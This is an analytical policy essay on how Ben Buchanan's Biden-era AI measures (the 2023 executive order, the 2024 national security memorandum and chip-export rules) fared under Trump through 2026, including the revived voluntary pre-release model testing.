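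Later that year he told ChinaTalk that the competition has three parts. The first is to build the best models, where American companies lead and their advantage in computing power helps most. The second is to spread a country's AI around the world, especially in developing countries. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under Biden, was thinking of this when he told the Carnegie Endowment that he worried about China dominating the "global AI stack", meaning the chips, data centres, models and services that others come to depend on. The third, which worries Buchanan most, is to adopt AI for national security.

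Buchanan is "deathly afraid" that Americans will invent AI and others will learn to fight with it. His example is the tank, which Britain and France developed during the First World War. Germany worked out how to use it and overran much of Europe in 1940. The comparison is a good one, because France had plenty of tanks in 1940, some of them better than the German ones. Germany's advantage came largely from radios, training and massing its tanks together. Buchanan wants someone to do for military AI what Admiral Hyman Rickover did for nuclear propulsion in the navy.

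This argument depends partly on how well China is adopting AI, which Buchanan acknowledges he does not know. He said Beijing should, in principle, find it easier to make companies and the state work together. He would "love to know" how far that is true in practice, and how closely firms such as Alibaba and Tencent work with the Chinese military.

Critics object that the idea of a race suits the companies. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the technology industry's power, argued in its 2023 report *Confronting Tech Power* that firms invoke China to fend off privacy and competition rules. In 2018, for example, a photographer captured Mark Zuckerberg's notes for his Senate testimony, which suggested answering calls to break up Facebook by saying that a break-up would strengthen Chinese companies. A critic could add that the memorandum offers AI developers faster permits, easier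 visas, protection from spies and a large new customer, while calling only for voluntary tests.

A government that wanted to stay ahead of China for its own reasons would have offered the companies much the same help, so the help does not show that the drafters were serving them. Neither document relaxed a safety rule because of China, and the order also directed agencies to stop dominant firms from using their control of chips, computing power and data against smaller competitors.

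The other main objection is about safety and war. Robert Wright argued on a Lawfare podcast that racing towards superintelligence is dangerously destabilising. Developers who fear losing have less time to test what they build, and a government that expects to lose may take drastic action first. Jordan Schneider raised a similar point when he interviewed Buchanan for ChinaTalk and asked what would happen if drones flew into American data centres. Buchanan agreed that no country should stake its whole future on superintelligence, but said he would never advise one to give up preeminence. Van Jackson and Michael Brenes argue more generally that rivalry with China threatens peace and weakens democracy at home (McBrien, Jackson and colleagues, 2025, *‘The Rivalry Peril’ with Van Jackson and Michael Brenes*).

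Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist at the Council on Foreign Relations, accepts more of the administration's aims. In the Council's *The AI Trilemma*, he says that American policymakers want to stay ahead of China, calm an anxious public and sustain innovation, and that these goals partly conflict. He told The Wire China that the chip controls have failed and that Washington should seek a safety agreement with Beijing, as it did with Moscow over nuclear weapons. Chhabra disagrees about the controls, saying in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* that without them the United States would be in "a much tighter race today".

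If Chhabra is right, the controls may have made AI safer, because a country with a comfortable lead can slow down and test without falling behind. That is probably the best answer to the critics, but it works only if the leading country is willing to give up some of its lead for caution. Buchanan warns that a lead only provides time, and he mostly wants the military and intelligence agencies to use that time to adopt AI, which would leave less of it for testing.

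Klein asked what else the government planned to do with the time, and why officials became vague about policy if such a powerful technology was only two or three years away. Buchanan replied that officials needed some humility, and that they could see the technology coming without having a 14-point plan for 2027 or 2028. The chip controls were a step the government could take early to gain some time, and the AI Safety Institute was meant to help the next administration decide how to use it.

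## What ended in January 2025 and what lasted

Buchanan had 42 days left in government when he spoke at CSIS on 9 December 2024, and he said he intended to use all of them to work on the electricity problem. In its final week, the Biden administration issued two large measures, one on power for data centres and one on chip exports. Both needed years of work by the next administration.

On 14 January 2025 Biden signed an order telling the Defense and Energy departments to find federal land where companies could build very large data centres at their own expense, with enough clean power to run them. The order followed from the energy task that the 2024 memorandum had given the chief of staff's office. Buchanan had told CSIS that he had gone "deep into the weeds on energy", so he very probably helped with the order, though nobody has described his part.

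The Commerce Department published its chip rule the next day. Sullivan had promised worldwide rules in October, and this one was much broader than the controls on China. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes a worldwide, tiered licensing system. Eighteen close allies could buy American AI chips almost freely. Countries under an American arms embargo, including China, could hardly buy them at all, and most others could buy them only within caps.

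Commerce set the caps in "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800 on this measure, and the standard cap for one country up to the end of 2027 was 790 million:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 chips.

That cap was half the capacity of a single cluster at the 2023 order's reporting threshold, although companies with special approval could build beyond it. The rule also put export controls on model weights for the first time. The controls covered unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in the order.

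Exporters did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May 2025, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Companies needed the time to prepare, but the delay also let the next administration drop the rule before that date.

### The fate of each instrument

By December 2026 Trump's administration had revoked, replaced or renamed everything in this table.

| Instrument | What happened to it | What remained in December 2026 |
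|---|---|---|
| 2023 order | Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 | Some safeguards on agencies' own use of AI, under new guidance |
| Reporting duty for large models | It ended with the order, before Commerce had finished its rule | None of it |
| AI Safety Institute | Commerce renamed it in June 2025 | Voluntary testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| 2024 memorandum | Trump rescinded and replaced it on 5 June 2026 | Similar instructions on adoption, purchasing and security |
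| Companion framework | Trump rescinded it with the memorandum | A requirement for officials to write a new policy |
| Chip-export rule | Commerce stopped enforcing it in May 2025 and rescinded most of it on 19 November 2026 | A few provisions, and new controls on some of the same countries |
| Order on data centres and energy | Trump revoked it on 23 July 2025 | Federal land and faster permits, without the clean-power conditions |

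Trump gave no reason for revoking the 2023 order on the day he did it. The order is one of 78 items in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which opens with complaints about diversity programmes, immigration and climate policy and mentions AI only in the title of Biden's order. He gave his reasons three days later in the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which describes certain existing AI policies as "barriers to American AI innovation".

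The second order had more practical effect. Revoking an order does not undo what agencies did under it, so Trump told his advisers to review every policy, regulation and other action taken under Biden's order. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his own policy. That December, in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he called Biden's approach an "attempt to paralyze this industry". That description is hard to reconcile with a reporting requirement that Commerce had expected to apply to 15 companies at most.

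The instructions on the government's own use of AI survived best. Trump gave OMB 60 days to revise Biden's guidance for civilian agencies. The replacement, issued in April 2025, kept the chief AI officers, the yearly inventories and a set of minimum safeguards for "high-impact" uses, a label that had also appeared in Biden's national security framework. The new guidance contains much less on discrimination.

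On 13 May 2025, two days before the chip rule's main compliance date, Commerce announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. Companies and several allied governments had objected to it. A year later, the Government Accountability Office decided in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the press release was itself a rule under the law that requires agencies to send new rules to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that Biden's chip rule was still legally in effect, although nobody was enforcing it.

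Commerce had sent a replacement to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrawn it in March, according to the Chemical Facility Security News blog post *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The formal rescission came in November. Until then, for 18 months, exporters had to work out for themselves which parts of the abandoned rule repeated older requirements that still applied.

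Trump replaced the energy order in July 2025, according to the notes to *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. Like the original, the new order offered federal land for data centres and faster permits, but Trump dropped the clean-power conditions and welcomed gas, coal and nuclear plants.

### The memorandum's calendar

The 2024 memorandum long outlasted the order that had called for it. On his first day back in office, Trump told his national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend by 6 March 2025 which ones to rescind. But he left the AI memorandum in force until June 2026, a total of 589 days, including 501 under his presidency.

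Much of what the 2024 memorandum relied on has since disappeared. The memorandum took its definitions from section 3 of the 2023 order. It also required officials to keep the accompanying framework consistent with OMB guidance, which OMB soon replaced, and to send a representative to a hiring task force that the order had created.

Inauguration day came 88 days after the memorandum was signed. Only two of the memorandum's dated tasks were due before then, and both were to set up committees. The remaining deadlines fell under the new administration, and the table gives some examples.

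| Due date | Days after signing | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 22 January 2025 | 90 | Review intelligence priorities; set up a committee on AI talent |
| 21 February 2025 | 120 | Build classified tests for hacking; write a strategy on international norms |
| 23 March 2025 | 150 | Study which allies could share military AI; issue minimum cybersecurity guidance |
| 22 April 2025 | 180 | Test two frontier models; issue each department's rules on AI in national security systems |
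| 22 May 2025 | 210 | Recommend changes to purchasing rules; plan classified tests for biology and chemistry |
| 21 July 2025 | 270 | Send the president the first full reports on progress |
| 17 April 2026 | 540 | Write guidance on computer-based biological research |

Agencies were also supposed to report every year for at least five years, so the drafters had planned as far ahead as 2030.

Little is known about which tasks the agencies completed. The AI Safety Institute came close to its target of testing two models before Biden left office. It tested OpenAI's o1 before the model's release in December 2024. The other model in its published tests was the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which strictly does not count because it came out two days before Biden signed the memorandum. In January 2025 the institute published a second draft of its guidance on misuse, which covered part of what the memorandum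 required by April.

There is no public sign that officials completed the tasks due on 22 January, or most of those due on 22 April. Some of the results would have been secret, so the lack of public evidence doesn't prove that agencies ignored the tasks. The classified testing may well have gone ahead, since it suited the new administration's interest in security. The strategy on international norms is less likely to have survived. The foreign aid agency USAID was supposed to help write it and then file a progress report on 21 July, but the administration closed USAID on 1 July.

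In hindsight, the 90 days between the NSC's draft and Biden's signature look like a harmful delay. If he had signed on 26 July 2024, every task with a deadline of 150 days or less would have been due while he was president. The 180-day tasks would have been due on 22 January 2025, two days after he left office, when most of the work would already have been done.

### Who left and who stayed

Rebuilding a staff takes years, much longer than restoring an old executive order. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the administration hired AI specialists in 2023 and 2024, probably more than a thousand, so that agencies could carry out its policies. Agencies had reported only 150 hires when Cruz began his investigation, so Buchanan must be counting either later recruits or a wider range of jobs.

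Nobody has published a count of how many of the AI recruits stayed. In February 2025 the new administration dismissed thousands of probationary employees, mostly people who had been in their posts for less than a year or two. Many of the AI recruits fit that description. Buchanan said of that period that it is "easier to burn things down than build them up".

The departure that troubled Buchanan most was that of Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's chief AI officer, whom he called one of the best civil servants he had ever worked with. He said that Laura Loomer, a far-right activist with influence over Trump, had got Nguyen fired. The NSA was due to run the 2024 memorandum's classified tests of AI models' hacking ability. Buchanan thought that the security agencies would adopt AI quickly only if their own leaders pushed them, and he feared the country was "going in the wrong direction".

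Nearly all of the political appointees would have left no matter who succeeded Biden, though another Democrat might have kept a few. Pirate Wires, a technology publication, looked at 35 former Biden staff members who had worked on AI policy and found that most of the senior ones had gone to universities and think tanks, and some to the industry. Buchanan went to Johns Hopkins University's school of international studies, Sullivan to Harvard and Reed to Common Sense Media. Kelly and Chhabra both joined Anthropic, which Buchanan also advises. Pirate Wires, which is unsympathetic to the group, describes its members as waiting in the hope of writing national policy again.

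Trump kept a version of Buchanan's post. His order of 23 January 2025 gave tasks to a "Special Advisor for AI and Crypto", the job David Sacks held. By 2026 Trump was also trying to recruit the kind of people his administration had dismissed. He told agencies to use special pay and hiring powers for AI specialists, and to create a reserve of outside experts on call. The reserve resembles the Biden administration's use of borrowed staff, which Cruz had attacked.

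### Early access to models returns

The largest reversal came on 2 June 2026, when Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It invites AI developers to give the government access to their most capable models before other outsiders get them. Officials had become worried about how well the newest models could find and exploit software flaws.

Trump nearly didn't sign the order. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) recount in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that the White House invited the heads of the leading AI companies to a signing ceremony in May, then cancelled it about three hours beforehand, when some were already flying to Washington. Sacks, who had already left his post, had called Trump that morning and reportedly warned him that a voluntary review could become a licensing system and slow American companies down. Trump said he "didn't like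 certain aspects" of the order. According to Daily, Halse and colleagues (2026) in *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, the May draft allowed a 90-day review. The version Trump signed allows up to 30 days.

Frazier and Rozenshtein mention an objection from Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, that developers had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, cutting each review from 90 days to 30 would reduce the number of models the government has to examine at any time from about six to about two.

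| | Reporting duty in the 2023 order | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Compulsory | Voluntary, with an explicit statement that it creates no licence |
| What the government receives | Training plans, security measures and test results | Access to the model itself |
| Which models | Over 10^26 training operations, for the time being | Those above a threshold on a classified test of hacking ability |
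| Dangers of concern | Weapons, hacking and loss of human control | Hacking |
| Who sets the threshold | Commerce secretary | Director of the NSA |
| Timing | Regular reports, with no link to release | Up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" get the model |

Access to a model is more useful than a company's account of it, because government testers can find dangers that the company missed or chose not to disclose. A threshold based on ability also covers developers who need less computing power to build capable models, whom the 2023 computing threshold could miss. But under the 2026 order the government learns of a model only if the developer volunteers the information, whereas the 2023 order would have required companies to report large training runs while still planning them.

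Biden's administration had paired the compulsory reports with voluntary testing at the AI Safety Institute, and Trump's order revives only the voluntary part. It also moves the central decision from a civilian standards agency to an intelligence agency, where outsiders will find it harder to check. Frazier and Rozenshtein worry that officials could use a secret benchmark to favor some companies over others when they help choose which "trusted partners" get a model early. They supported the order anyway because they thought the cyber threats justified its drawbacks.

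The arrangement may not be fully voluntary. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. A Lawfare analysis published that October called the result a licensing system in practice. If so, companies now face a system that is stricter than Biden's reporting duty and much less predictable, since the 2023 order set out their obligations in advance.

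Some of the pressure in Congress for compulsory rules now came from Trump's own party. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said he "would go farther" and promoted a bill with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal that would require developers to take part in Energy Department evaluations. Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed testing before release and wanted the NSA to lead it. Bernie Sanders complained that a voluntary order did almost nothing to protect people.

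### The replacement memorandum

Three days later Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Its third section "rescinds and replaces" Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance", so it also rescinded the framework.

Many of the new instructions are consistent with the old memorandum. Agencies must buy frontier models faster, share them and the computers that run them, train their staff, and help AI companies protect themselves from spies. Trump gave the security agencies 120 days to start closing the gap between the models available to the public and those available to their own employees. Buchanan had asked for much the same in late 2025, urging that new releases from Google or Anthropic reach classified networks quickly. A month before the new memorandum, the Pentagon had announced agreements with eight AI companies to do this.

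The protections changed more. Trump dropped the framework's list of banned uses, its high-impact category for security agencies and its system of waivers. He required agencies to obey the law and respect civil liberties, banned the use of AI for censorship or unlawful surveillance, and made commanders and agency heads responsible. Officials had 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to write a new governance policy. Trump also dropped the framework's rule on keeping people involved in decisions about nuclear weapons. The replacement's public text does not mention nuclear weapons, though its classified annex or other Pentagon policies may still require human control.

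In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. The complaint has some merit, because officials already had to obey the law, so a general duty to do so adds little, while Biden's narrow bans had at least named particular uses. But critics had also doubted that the security agencies would enforce Biden's rules against themselves.

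The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says that Biden's memorandum burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and fostered dependence on single vendors. The second charge does not fit the text, in which Biden told agencies to promote competition among suppliers. It better describes what happened later, when the government fell out with Anthropic after coming to rely on its models. Trump's memorandum forbids arrangements that let a company disable or alter a system the military depends on, and directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly defy his policy. As Breaking Defense pointed out, it also allows waivers, which could cover the NSA's use of Anthropic's Mythos model.

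Observers disagreed about whether the two June documents made policy more or less cautious. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described the memorandum as a decisive move from cautious governance to fast adoption. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) described both documents as more cautious than earlier policy. They disagreed because they used different starting points, as the June policy was less cautious than Biden's but more cautious than Trump's own policy of early 2025.

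### Whether Buchanan's forecast held

At CSIS, Gregory Allen had asked Buchanan what the next administration had to keep. Trump's party had already promised to repeal the 2023 order. Buchanan joked that whatever he left out would be "on the chopping block", then predicted "far more continuity than not continuity". He listed building AI infrastructure at home, making systems safe, attracting talent, using AI in national security and keeping China from building the technology on its own. He did not consider these partisan ideas, though he expected some disagreement over how AI applied to domestic agencies.

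Allen thought the forecast plausible because Trump's first administration had also taken an interest in AI safety and standards. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 further supported the forecast. The plan called for government evaluations of frontier models and screening of DNA orders. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that it also included tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, but that "they just haven't done it yet."

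The forecast was most clearly right about infrastructure and military adoption, where Trump pursued Biden's aims with fewer conditions and more enthusiasm. It was most clearly wrong about talent. Biden had made bringing skilled foreigners to the United States a national security priority, but in September 2025 Trump put a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire them.

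The government loosened some limits on chip sales to China and kept others. In January 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ended its presumption that it would refuse licences to sell certain chips to China, and officials now judge each application separately (BIS, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). Buchanan's group would never have proposed that change. Yet the bureau confirmed in May that companies headquartered in China still need a licence for advanced chips, even when they take delivery elsewhere. The law firm Greenberg Traurig traces that requirement to November 2023.

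The November 2026 rule goes further than Biden did on one point. The 2023 order would have required cloud companies only to report foreign customers who trained very large models. Now a company needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies, wherever the centre is. The threshold is 12 million in total processing performance:

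12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100 chips.

This is less than one percent of the cluster size in the 2023 order. Even so, 760 such chips running at 40 percent of full speed could, in about four months, do the roughly 3.3 × 10^24 operations needed to train DeepSeek's V3.

The new rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned customers. Biden's abandoned rule had capped sales to all five countries, so Commerce restored part of that policy in the same document that rescinded the rule. BIS (2026) credits the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which suggests the push came from outside the bureau.

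Whether Buchanan's work lasted is hardest to judge on safety. For more than a year the Trump administration spoke of AI rules mainly as obstacles, though it kept the testing centre. Then it asked for earlier access to models than Biden had secured by presidential order. It probably did so more out of concern about the new models' hacking abilities than out of respect for Buchanan's work, so the continuity may show only that both administrations faced the same problem.

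Buchanan's prediction of "far more continuity than not" was too optimistic. It was fairly accurate for the national security aims, but his exception for domestic agencies covered most of the 2023 order, including its provisions on patients, workers, tenants and consumers. He was a serving official speaking to an audience that included people who might influence the next administration, so he had good reason to present the policies as ones a Republican could keep.

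### What the administration had prepared for

In a March 2025 interview, Buchanan told Ezra Klein that "we were building a foundation for something that was coming". He said it would not arrive while they were in office and that the next team would have to deal with it. Klein was frustrated that officials who expected so much so soon had so little policy to propose. He pointed out that nearly everything was voluntary and that the government had asked companies only to share safety data. He wondered whether the administration's argument with its Silicon Valley critics was about anything more than tone.

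Buchanan replied that a government has to understand what it is doing, and why, before it acts. The new team would have to decide how far to regulate as the technology arrived.

Buchanan had a fair point about the danger of writing detailed rules too early. The 10^26 threshold was outdated within three years, and a strict licensing law built around it would have become outdated just as quickly. But a government can prepare for a technology without predicting exactly what it will do, by securing money, staff and legal powers that last beyond an election. The administration's preparations were weakest in this respect. The AI Safety Institute had no permanent legal basis, the reporting rule was still a proposal, and the memorandum left most of its work to the next president.

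Congress was responsible for some of this, since only it could have passed new laws and budgets, but it was not to blame for the executive branch's slow pace. The Commerce Department took more than ten months after the 2023 order to propose a permanent reporting rule. If the department had finished the rule, Trump's officials would have needed a formal process to repeal it, as they did with the chip rule, which stayed in the regulations for 22 months. They could still have refused to enforce the reporting rule, but the next president could have revived it.

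The testing centre is the best evidence for Buchanan's side. When officials became alarmed about hacking in 2026, the government already had a body that had agreements with AI companies and experience examining their unreleased models. But the government still had no settled way to decide what to do with the results. Frazier and Rozenshtein thought only Congress could provide one as long as a single telephone call could stop an executive order on the day it was due to be signed.
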